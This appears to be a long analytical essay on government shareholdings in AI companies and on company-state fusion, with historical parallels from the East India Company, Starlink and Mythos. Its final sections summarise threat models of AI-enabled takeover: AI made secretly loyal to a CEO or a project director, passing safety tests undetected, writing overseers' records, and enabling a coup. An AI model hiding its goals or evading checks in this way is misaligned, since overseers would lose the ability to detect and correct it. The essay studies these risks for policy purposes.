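American experience also suggests that a government may not need shares to influence a company. Days before the Intel deal, Trump had called for the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his past ties to China. According to CBS News, Trump told reporters that he had suggested the stake to Tan and that Tan had agreed. Intel was then still waiting for its grants. The government got the shares because it already had power over the company. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, in which the government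 owned no shares, began looking for a replacement for its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The board reinstated him eleven days after he had stepped down, following personal outreach from Trump.

### The American proposals

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, which relies on reporting by the news site NOTUS. Under the proposal discussed in later talks, companies would hand over shares voluntarily, and the returns could fund a dividend for every household. The Next Web regards this as reputation management as much as fiscal policy, and cites a poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

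In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in growth from AI. On 5 June, Trump told reporters that the public could become a partner in AI companies and that people would then like AI better. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats this as an endorsement of the logic behind Senator Bernie Sanders's much larger plan, though Trump did not commit to an amount or terms.

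Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, reports that by July Altman and his colleagues had put a figure on the proposal. They suggested that each leading American AI company put 5% of its equity into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. It was unclear whether other companies supported the plan, and it might need an act of Congress. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that Altman's version gives up no board seats, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a basic income financed by taxes on AI companies. At the time, officials were asking OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. This gave the company an obvious reason to offer the government something, so it is hard to call the offer entirely voluntary.

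Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced his bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the equity of AI companies, payable in shares. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the threshold at $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that this would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

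The companies would pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a free-market think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to its staff, it would have to issue more to the government.

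A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The President would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would also choose directors for each company's board. These directors would have to promote goals such as public safety and worker welfare even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

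*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. But that dividend would total $350 billion, and paying some 340 million people $1,000 each would take about $340 billion of it, leaving almost nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also promises.

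The source of the cash is also unclear. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A fund full of companies that pay no dividends would presumably have to sell shares, which would give the public income but reduce its votes. If share prices stayed flat and the fund sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from half to about 30% in ten years.

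| Arrangement | Income | Votes | Special rights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 9.9% | Yes | Yes, but mostly promised to the board | A right to buy more shares if Intel gives up control of its factories | In force |
| US Steel golden share | None | None in ordinary matters | Vetoes and one director | In force |
| ByteDance subsidiary, 1% | Trivial | Trivial | One of three directors | Agreed in 2021 |
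| Altman's 5% | Yes, for a public fund | Not settled | No board seats | Only talks reported |
| Sanders's 50% | Yes, for a public fund | Half | Directors with public duties | Not passed |

### Objections from Sacks and from the constitution

David Sacks, the former AI czar, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. He feared a government AI that could rewrite history, watch Americans, and make access to benefits depend on approved behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). His warning applies much more to Sanders's bill than to Altman's idea, since a fund with a 5% stake and no board seats could hardly order a company to do any of this.

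Even under the bill, the commission's half of the votes would let it block decisions but not pass them alone, so the company and the state could formally still refuse each other. But these disputes would take place in the boardroom, where outsiders might never hear of them, and American Action Forum suspects that the private directors would give way for fear of retaliation. The commission might also be less independent than its name suggests. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several supposedly independent agencies while they challenged their removal. If a president could dismiss commissioners in the same way, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

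The bill could also fail in court. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that seizing half of a company's stock would be such a taking. Supporters answer that this is a tax, and that a government may collect a tax in goods. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The ruling supports the form of payment, but the shells gave Maryland no say in how the oyster packers ran their businesses, so a court could accept payment in shares and still object to the voting rights attached to them.

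A second constitutional rule requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. Glogower (2024), in *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power*, calls this impracticable or impossible today, and criticises the Supreme Court for relying so heavily on a tax's formal label. Dividing a tax this way would be especially awkward for an industry concentrated in a few western states. Sanders's bill labels its levy an excise on AI activity, which would avoid the rule if judges accepted the label.

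A voluntary transfer avoids most of these problems, but other shareholders might sue the directors for giving away billions of dollars. The directors would then have to argue that the company got something valuable in return, which could be hard to say in public because the same government decides on the company's export licences.

### What the government had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, no frontier AI company was publicly known to have agreed to give or sell shares to the US government. At the start of the month, CBS News reported federal stakes in 41 companies, but none of the examples it named was an AI laboratory. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the September safety accord. The terms reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* cover audits and board committees but not shares.

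The government was at least considering a stake in Nvidia. In late November Trump said that he would have loved one but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, then told the *New York Post* that it was "probably not too late". The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that the government has no unpaid grants to Nvidia that it could convert into shares, as it did with Intel. However, under a licensing rule of January 2026, it takes a cut of some of Nvidia's AI chip sales to China, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*.

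Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute as saying that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one. DeHaven also distinguishes the AI proposals from the funds of Norway and Alaska, which invest income from resources those governments already owned or controlled. Sanders in effect replies that the public does have a prior claim, because companies trained AI on the collective knowledge of humanity. That may justify a payment to the public, but it doesn't settle whether the government should hold shares or collect a tax.

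### A worked example: 5% of OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. The United States has roughly 135 million households, so each household's part of the fund would be worth about $520. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders proposes for his own fund, each household would receive about $26 a year.

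Suppose a regulator finds a serious fault in OpenAI's newest model and orders the company to withhold it, and investors then value OpenAI 10% lower. The company would lose $140 billion in value, and the public fund would lose $7 billion, or about $52 per household. Even if the order was right, newspapers would report the loss the next morning but not an accident that the order prevented.

A fall of this size is plausible. OpenAI completed its fundraising in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, almost 11% below its target. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the weaker mood to worries about infrastructure spending and new obstacles to data centres after the midterm elections. The target was never a market price, so nobody lost that money, but the difference gives an idea of how much politics can move the value of such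 a fund.

Seven billion dollars is still very little for a government that collects more than $5 trillion a year. Under Sanders's bill, the same event would cost the fund $70 billion on OpenAI alone. If a strict new law cut the value of every company in the fund by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses, but that is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

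### The regulator as shareholder

A government that owns part of a company has a financial reason to regulate it leniently, though it is harder to establish how strong that reason is in practice. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned facilities in the United States broke clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones, and were less likely to be penalised for it. But governments owned those facilities outright and ran them as public services, so the finding may not apply to a 5% holding.

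General Motors is a closer case. The US government owned about 61% of the company after its bankruptcy in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, a defect eventually linked to more than 100 deaths. The federal safety regulator had looked at the evidence in 2010, while the government was the main owner, and decided against an investigation. But it had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned no shares in GM, so the 2010 decision need not reflect leniency toward a government-owned company. Poor information and ordinary caution can explain both decisions.

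Defenders of government shareholdings can point out that corporate tax already gives the government an interest in company profits. At the US federal rate of 21%, it collects $21 on $100 of taxable profit, and a 5% holding would entitle it to less than $4 of the remaining $79. If an interest in profits made regulators lenient, the tax should already have caused most of that leniency.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a 5% stake would corrupt an otherwise disinterested state, but it overlooks some differences between taxes and shares. Tax revenue comes from whichever company earns the profits. If a safety order drives OpenAI's customers to Anthropic, the Treasury loses little, but a fund that owns only OpenAI shares loses a lot. Altman's idea of equal contributions from all the leading companies would reduce the state's bias towards OpenAI, but would still bias it towards the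 existing leaders over newcomers and against stricter rules for the industry.

The value of a tradable stake also responds to news faster than tax revenue does. OpenAI can lose money for years and owe little tax, but its valuation changes within hours of news about a future model. The government's Intel shares reached a value of $61 billion in 2026, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. Officials who manage such a holding could also profit by selling just before the government announced an order, the insider trading problem that Trump mentioned. To prevent this, the fund would need managers who receive no information from the regulator.

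A board seat gives the government's director access to inside information. She might learn months before the public that a model had failed a safety test. Under ordinary company law, she owes loyalty to the company and may have to keep this confidential. Sanders's bill would let her put public safety first. But if she had voted to release the model and it then caused harm, the government would be investigating a decision that its own representative had approved. This conflict of interest seems a more serious threat to enforcement than holding a few billion dollars of shares through a fund.

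Public directors could also make companies stricter, which is what Sanders wants. If every leading company had directors working for the same commission, those directors could persuade all the companies to hold back a dangerous kind of model, whereas a company acting alone would fear losing customers to its rivals. The American Action Forum sees this arrangement as a danger, since competition law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors. The bill would forbid the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, but this seems hard to enforce when all the directors have the same instructions. Citizens might get safer releases but lose some of the protection they get when rivals expose one another's faults.

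A government's financial interests can bias its regulation of a company even if it owns no shares in it. The US government's cut of Nvidia's sales to China rewards it for approving exports that it is supposed to restrict. Officials' private investments may be a greater source of bias. Trump holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to CBS News, although the White House says that outside institutions manage his investments independently. Some Democratic lawmakers want to investigate the federal stakes, and their party's new majority makes some external oversight likely.

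### Dividends and leverage

Some supporters hope that shares would give citizens power as well as money. Under Sanders's bill, the commission would hold the voting rights, although Lichtenberg describes the bill as granting them to ordinary Americans. Citizens could influence the commission only indirectly, as they do a regulator, by electing the President and the senators who choose its members. Altman's proposal doesn't specify who would vote the 5%, and the holder might agree to vote with the board, as the government did at Intel.

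A dividend doesn't by itself give citizens leverage over the government, because the government can withhold the payment and citizens gain nothing they can withhold in return. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of that year's dividend, cutting each resident's payment from about $2,000 to about $1,000. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend depended on the legislature's annual budget and was subject to the governor's veto, like any other spending.

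Alaskans were furious, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised full payments. So the dividend gave voters a strong reason to watch their government. But even with free elections throughout, they didn't get the full amount back as a regular payment, and the dividend for 2025 was again $1,000. People who lived mainly on such payments and had no meaningful vote would be exposed to the economic leverage that Kulveit and colleagues warn of.

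The government could instead give each citizen shares outright. It could not easily take them back, because the Fifth Amendment would protect them as it protects the shares of OpenAI's present owners. But poor households would probably sell them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold them cheaply to buyers who gained control of the companies. A rule against selling would prevent this, but $520 of shares would give a citizen negligible voting power unless the owners organised to vote together.

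### Gulf funds

Foreign governments have been quicker than the US government to buy stakes in American AI companies. MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI's funding round in November 2026, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu*. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, had invested $3 billion in xAI that February, becoming a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

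These governments are shareholders without regulatory power over OpenAI in the United States, where they can't license its models or investigate its executives. They have influence because the companies need their money and, increasingly, because they are customers. While OpenAI was seeking capital in the region, it agreed to help the Abu Dhabi government convert its policies and regulations into machine-readable form, and to explore investment tools with Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign funds, according to Mint's *OpenAI's next big moves?*. OpenAI could turn down any of this work, but it loses more than $10 billion a quarter and would be reluctant to offend an investor that might fund its next round.

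## Companies that take on the work of the state

OpenAI has agreed to convert Abu Dhabi's regulations into machine-readable form. Regulations are often ambiguous, and somebody has to decide what an unclear one means before a computer can apply it. OpenAI is an ordinary supplier if the emirate's lawyers make those decisions, but if they are too busy and OpenAI's engineers decide instead, the engineers are making law in a small way. Fusion can begin like this from the company's side, when a government hands over some of its own work and later can't take it back.

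### Supplying, running and deciding

A company can supply tools for a state function, run the function, or decide how the state uses it. If a company sells software for sorting claims to an office that pays unemployment benefits, it only supplies a tool, because officials still do the work. If the company's own employees and systems process the claims under rules that officials wrote, the company runs the function. If it also chooses the rules, such as how unusual a claim must look before payments stop, it decides who gets public money.

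Governments have long paid companies to build warships and run prisons without fusing with them, because officials set the rules and could hire another company. Software makes it harder for officials to keep control of the rules. For example, a system that flags suspicious claims needs a threshold, and whoever sets it makes a policy choice, even if officials don't notice.

Such choices mattered in Michigan, where the unemployment agency introduced an automated system called MiDAS in 2013. For almost two years the system accused people of fraud, often because their records didn't match their employers'. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations that no human had checked and found that 93% were wrong. Outside contractors had built the system, but the agency had approved its rules, so no company had taken power from the state. Claimants could also find out who had accused them, and in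 2022 Michigan's supreme court let them seek damages from the state. Their case would have been harder if the agency could have blamed a supplier's secret settings.

### How dependence grows

An agency usually becomes dependent on a supplier gradually. For example, 60 planners in an army logistics office might start using an AI model to draft supply plans. In the first year they correct most of the drafts. By the fourth year the drafts are better, the army has not replaced planners who retired, and the remaining 15 mostly approve what they see. A few years later nobody in the office has written a plan without the model, so nobody can easily tell whether a plan is good or only looks good.

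By then, switching suppliers has become expensive, because the office would have to move its data, get security clearance for another company's engineers and run both systems side by side for months. The supplier's settings have also become policy. If its engineers set the model to put fuel ahead of medical supplies, the army now follows that priority, though no general chose it. An office could avoid much of this by keeping ten human planners trained and a second supplier under contract, but both would look wasteful in any year when nothing went wrong.

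American agencies have been buying AI on terms that could lead to such dependence. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. This is inexpensive marketing for the companies, but agencies may face high costs later if they reorganise their work around a product before they know its real price. The same month, the US Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir, a data analysis company, into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The army expected lower prices and less paperwork, and it doesn't have to spend the full amount. In March 2026, Reuters reported that the Pentagon would make Palantir's Maven system, which helps officers find and choose targets, a permanent military programme with stable funding.

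The government's break with Anthropic in early 2026 showed that some agencies depend on their AI supplier much more than others. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model within days, whereas the Department of War gave itself six months. Staff who use a chatbot to draft emails will hardly notice a change of model, but replacing one inside a classified system requires retesting everything connected to it. AI could also make switching easier, because a capable model can rewrite the software that ties an agency to its old supplier, provided the agency has somebody who can judge whether the new software works.

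### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the best historical example of a company-state, because it supplied and ran services that people now expect governments to handle, and eventually made the decisions about them too. The English Crown chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Phillips and Sharman argue in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020) that companies of this kind, rather than states, drove European expansion from the seventeenth century onwards. These companies appealed to rulers because their investors would pay for distant trade and conquest that a king could not afford or manage.

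The charters gave the Company many of the powers of a government. It could make laws and punish offenders as long as it did not contradict English law. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. By the end of the 1670s it had also gained sovereignty over Bombay and the right to mint money. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) bases this account on the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders.

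Historians once described the English East India Company as a trading firm that became a government almost by accident, after it conquered Bengal. Stern (2011), in *The Company-State*, argues that it had governed and seen itself as a government long before then. In 1689, the directors told their council in Bombay that raising revenue mattered as much as trade. They also told their agents to obtain grants from the Mughal emperor, who ruled most of India, in the Company's name rather than the English nation's. The Company then had permission from both the English Crown and the emperor, and could use its grants from one to limit its obligations to the other.

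The conquest of Bengal made the East India Company far more powerful. In 1757 its army defeated the nawab, the ruler of Bengal, at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the diwani, the right to collect the province's taxes. The nawab kept his title. Robert Clive, who had led the army at Plassey, explained to the directors that a figurehead would avoid offending other Europeans, who might refuse to recognise the Company as ruler. In 1769 he told Parliament that the Company was sovereign over twenty million people and had an army of fifty thousand.

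The right to collect taxes did not make the Company look after the people who paid them. A famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor soon afterwards, reported to the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and that the Company had still collected more revenue in 1771 than before the famine. The Company depended on Bengal's taxes, but its shareholders lived in England, and in the short run its officers could make the survivors pay the taxes that the dead would have owed.

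The British state had a financial reason to be lenient. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year, so Parliament profited from the conquests it was supposed to supervise. Within a few years, war, corruption and lost tea sales in America left the Company unable to pay, and it had to ask for a loan.

Parliament used the loan to impose conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 capped dividends until the Company repaid the money, and forbade its officials to trade for themselves or accept presents. It also created a governor-general with a council of four, and provided for a royal court in Calcutta. But Lord North, the prime minister, avoided the question of who owned Bengal and left the Company's monopoly in place because, as Srivastava explains, it was the main means of bringing Indian wealth to Britain.

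Even with the new act, Parliament struggled to control Hastings, whom it had made governor-general. In June 1782 it called on the directors to dismiss him for unlawfully imprisoning an Indian ruler. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, because he was fighting a war and had begun to win it. A letter to India and its reply took about ten months, so neither Parliament nor the directors could run the war from London. An AI company could gain similar freedom from oversight if its systems made thousands of decisions before an overseer had read about the first.

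### What the Board of Control checked

Parliament tried again in 1784 with Pitt's India Act, which set up the Board of Control, a group of up to six senior royal advisers that included the finance minister and a secretary of state. According to Banglapedia's *Board of Control*, its task was to "superintend, direct and control" everything to do with civil government, the army and revenue in British India. *1784 India Act* explains that the Board saw all the Company's papers and could give the directors binding orders. In an emergency it could send orders directly to India.

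The directors kept control of the trade and most appointments, though the King could remove the people they appointed. A year earlier, a bill to give the appointments to commissioners chosen by Parliament had failed, largely because opponents feared that ministers would use well-paid jobs in India to buy votes at home. Leaving the jobs with the Company was partly meant to prevent this, while the Board protected the government from the Company.

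The Board loosely resembles the Oversight Committee in AI 2027. Officials and company men both had a say in the same administration, but they sat in separate bodies. Chandra (1932), in *The relations between the court of directors and the board of commissioners*, calls it a "dyarchy", or rule by two, because the bodies' powers overlapped. The system lasted until 1858 with few important changes.

The Board gave ministers real power over the Company. Directors could no longer send political instructions to India without showing them to the Board, and Parliament had a minister to question when things went wrong. In 1788 Parliament confirmed that the Board could use the Company's Indian revenues to pay for royal regiments that ministers sent to India. The directors objected to the expense, which Indian taxpayers ultimately paid.

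By custom, the directors also gave the Board's president a share of the appointments, which weakened the division between the two bodies that Parliament had wanted. Parliament had declared in the act that conquest in India was contrary to the nation's wishes and honour, yet the Company defeated Mysore twice by 1799 and ruled most of the subcontinent half a century later. The directors often complained about these wars, mainly because they were expensive.

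The people of India gained almost nothing from the arrangement. They had no vote for Parliament, no seat on the Board and no right to see its papers. Some could petition officials or bring a case in Calcutta, but neither gave them a say in their taxes. Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament, took up their complaints when the House of Lords tried Hastings for misconduct from 1788 to 1795. The trial publicised the Company's violence and corruption and helped make the case for tighter control, but the Lords acquitted Hastings.

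In 1833 Parliament ended all trade by the East India Company and left it to govern India on Britain's behalf. Parliament also guaranteed the Company's shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year out of Indian tax revenue. Thomas Babington Macaulay, then secretary to the Board of Control, said that year it was strange for a society of traders to command a larger army than the British government directly managed.

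That army also gave Indians their only leverage, because the Company relied on Indian soldiers. In 1857 most regiments in its Bengal army either mutinied or were disarmed by officers who feared they would. British forces brutally crushed the rebellion, and in 1858 Parliament abolished the Board and transferred the government of India to the Crown. By withholding their labour, the soldiers had helped bring down the Company, though British rule continued. People living under a company-state with an automated army would not have even this leverage.

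Britain took 85 years to get from the Regulating Act to direct rule of India. Phillips and Sharman think that states dropped company-states once they could do the work themselves, and according to Raianu (2025), Stern's account also ends with a centralising state taking over the empire. This precedent is less reassuring for AI than it may seem, because Britain built up its army and civil service without the Company's permission, whereas a modern government might strengthen its administration using AI from the company it wanted to control.

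### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX has made decisions that affected the course of a war, although no AI company collects taxes or commands an army. When Russia's invasion disrupted Ukraine's communications in February 2022, SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet service there within hours of a Ukrainian minister's public request. Ukrainian forces soon used Starlink to coordinate artillery and fly drones, while SpaceX supplied the terminals, ran the network and decided where it worked.

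In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to the Russian-held port of Sevastopol for a naval drone attack. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, that American sanctions prevented coverage of Crimea, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, which SpaceX disputed. In refusing the Sevastopol request, a private citizen made a decision about the limits of a war that a government would normally make.

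Governments have since recovered part of that power. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine in June 2023, which made the US government a paying customer with terms to enforce. In February 2026, after Russian forces had begun using Starlink on attack drones, SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry introduced a register of approved terminals and cut off the rest. The ministry could now decide which terminals to register, but it still depended on SpaceX to block the others.

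The American government depends on SpaceX too. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, a government review then found that most of the contracts were too important to cancel. For a short time, each side depended on the other too much to refuse it. But the company and the government remained separate, and the public could follow the whole quarrel on social media.

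### Executives in uniform

Also in June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief then advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, was meant to give the army part-time advice on adopting new technology. OpenAI announced its first large Pentagon contract three days later, though nothing suggests that the commissions influenced it.

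Commissioning company executives as army officers is a weak form of fusion. Lieutenant colonels don't decide what the army buys, conflict-of-interest law bars them from official matters that affect their own finances, and the army said they would not work on their companies' contracts. The commissions may give the state a little more control over the companies, because reserve officers have to obey orders when on duty. The more likely danger is that the army comes to see its problems the way its suppliers do. An executive who believes that commanders need more AI can give honest advice that also enlarges his company's market.

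### Who gets Mythos

Anthropic took on a different kind of public decision in April 2026, when it announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company didn't release it to the public. Instead it gave access to about 50 organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that these trusted partners included big technology companies and banks, and that Anthropic added another 150 organisations on 2 June. Soon after the April announcement, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model.

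Governments normally decide who gets scarce protection first, as with vaccines in an epidemic. A bank in Anthropic's programme can repair its systems early, while a small-town water utility outside it has to wait. Anthropic had good reasons to choose by itself at first. It knew the model, it had to act quickly, and the government was fighting it in court. But the utility had no published ranking and nobody to appeal to, and a company may think first of organisations it already does business with.

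Letting officials choose the early partners doesn't solve the problem either. The executive order of June 2026 gave the government a part in selecting them, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned in O'Brien's report that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it disliked. When the government later ordered Anthropic to temporarily block access to its models, the company's partners had even less say. Published criteria and an outside body to hear complaints would help a hospital that was passed over more than moving a closed decision from the company to the government. Officials could still keep the technical details secret.

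### A chief executive who ends up in control

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a scenario in which the chief executive of an AI company comes to control the American government, the reverse of what happened to the East India Company, which Britain eventually absorbed. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in October 2025, using the fictional company OpenBrain and the timeline from AI 2027. OpenBrain's chief executive fears that officials will push him aside once they understand what he has built, so he secretly makes the company's AI loyal to himself.

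The President then creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives. It takes away the chief executive's special access and makes decisions by vote, but the votes hardly matter because the AI that advises the committee already works for the chief executive. The government merges OpenBrain's American rivals into the project. Their executives suspect the chief executive and insist on testing the AI, but the tests find nothing. By 2028 he is hugely popular, and a politician close to him becomes president.

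He gradually fills the President's staff with people loyal to him and becomes a "shogun-like figure" without needing a coup. The President keeps the office and the ceremonies, much as the nawab kept his title in Bengal. Most people enjoy peace and prosperity, though Kastner warns that the same events could also lead to a police state or genocide.

The scenario depends on four premises:

- AI developers learn how to give an AI the goals they want.
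- Nobody can reliably check what goals an AI actually has.
- One company and one country are far ahead of everyone else.
- The chief executive wants power and takes the opportunity.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges some tension between the first two premises, since a developer who can't check an AI's goals can hardly be sure of having set them. The chief executive has the same problem, because he couldn't tell an AI that serves him from one that is only using him until it was too late. Kastner hopes this will deter some people from trying.

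Members of the project guess that, if AI doesn't take over by itself, there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use it to become dictator. They would raise the figure if it included small groups. If the chance of an AI takeover were 50%, the overall chance of a chief executive becoming dictator this way would be 1% to 10%. The guesses cover every way this might happen, and Kastner describes his story as one of a few that seem about equally likely. The range is wide because so little is known, but even its lower end would justify precautions, since the outcome might be permanent.

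A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, on the forum LessWrong, questions whether hidden influence could achieve so much. The commenter guesses that subtle manipulation, such as adjusting what people see on social media, would raise a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator at most tenfold. Odds of one in a thousand would then rise to about one in a hundred. The commenter has little confidence in this estimate, and nobody has observed an AI that is far better than people at politics. But the commenter is right that the starting odds matter, because a very unlikely event remains unlikely even if its odds rise tenfold.

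The AI Futures Project thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a takeover more easily than it could prevent AI from developing goals of its own. It recommends early transparency about what happens inside AI companies and tamper-proof oversight of all their employees, including the chief executive. It also suggests that powerful models should follow the published Spec even when only insiders use them. In the story, oversight begins after the AI has changed sides. Overseers may then learn much less from the company's records than the Board of Control could learn from the East India Company's papers, because a single loyal AI could have written all the records.

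The founders of OpenAI worried about the same danger. In an email included in court documents from Musk's lawsuit and quoted by the AI Futures Project, co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Musk against any arrangement that would let him make himself dictator. The email shows that people inside the industry took the possibility seriously, but it is not evidence of how likely it is.

### Force, courts and territory

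States have police, soldiers and courts, and they control the land on which data centres stand. They can arrest a chief executive, freeze a company's accounts or cut off its electricity. Britain's experience with the East India Company suggests that these powers matter a great deal. By 1800 the Company had a larger army than the Crown, but its army was in India, while its directors, its shareholders and the legal basis of its monopoly were in London, where Parliament could reach them. The nawabs of Bengal, by contrast, lost to the Company because it had beaten their army and controlled their treasury. So far, governments can reach frontier AI companies as Parliament could reach the directors. Anthropic blocked access to its models when the US government ordered it to, and no AI company has soldiers to resist such an order.

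Besides his four premises, Kastner takes for granted that AI will do so much of the work of armies and agencies that whoever controls the AI also controls them. This objection disputes only that assumption. As long as people do this work, a judge who signs an arrest warrant can expect police officers to carry it out, however capable the suspect's software is.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) explains why that expectation may not last. Automated forces would not refuse an illegal order, and Fisher worries mostly that commanders and political leaders could then seize power. A company could benefit from the same change only if it had more control over the machines than the commander did. In Kastner's story, the military is reluctant to depend on OpenBrain's AI but asks it to write software for autonomous weapons, and fails to find the flaws the AI leaves in the code.

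Governments can still avoid depending on a single AI company by running models on their own computers, buying from several suppliers, and keeping people who know how to do the work in jobs that involve force. An army could measure its dependence by switching off one supplier's systems for a week during an exercise and checking whether its units could still find their fuel.

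## Does fusion concentrate power?

The argument that fusing a frontier AI company with the state concentrates power has five premises:

1. The company and the state hold different resources. The company has models and talent, and the state has force and law.
2. Seizing power, or making existing power permanent, takes both.
3. While the company and the state are separate, each can refuse to help the other, or expose it.
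4. Fusion removes that refusal.
5. AI that replaces staff and soldiers removes the remaining people who could refuse.

If all five premises are true, fusion lets a small group rule without needing anyone else's consent. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the second is false if taken literally.

### How a small group could gain power

Much of the argument draws on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and persuasion. Forethought thinks heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to seize power with such systems.

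It describes three routes, which can overlap. A head of state or a commander could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys only him. The leaders of an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to themselves, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to any AI they help build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outplan everyone else.

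All three appear in "Project Prometheus", an imaginary project in which the US government centralises frontier AI in 2030. Its director, Nathan Reeves, replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him, then makes later systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces test these systems and find nothing wrong, because no outside organisation still has comparable expertise. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, military robots surround the White House and Reeves takes power.

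The government is one of the losers in this story. It founded the project for its own security, but once the project outgrew every competitor, nobody was left who could tell the government what Reeves was doing. The story is only an illustration, and no coup has yet worked this way. Forethought thinks several companies of similar strength would still leave a serious risk, but a significantly lower one than a single project would.

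### What each side holds

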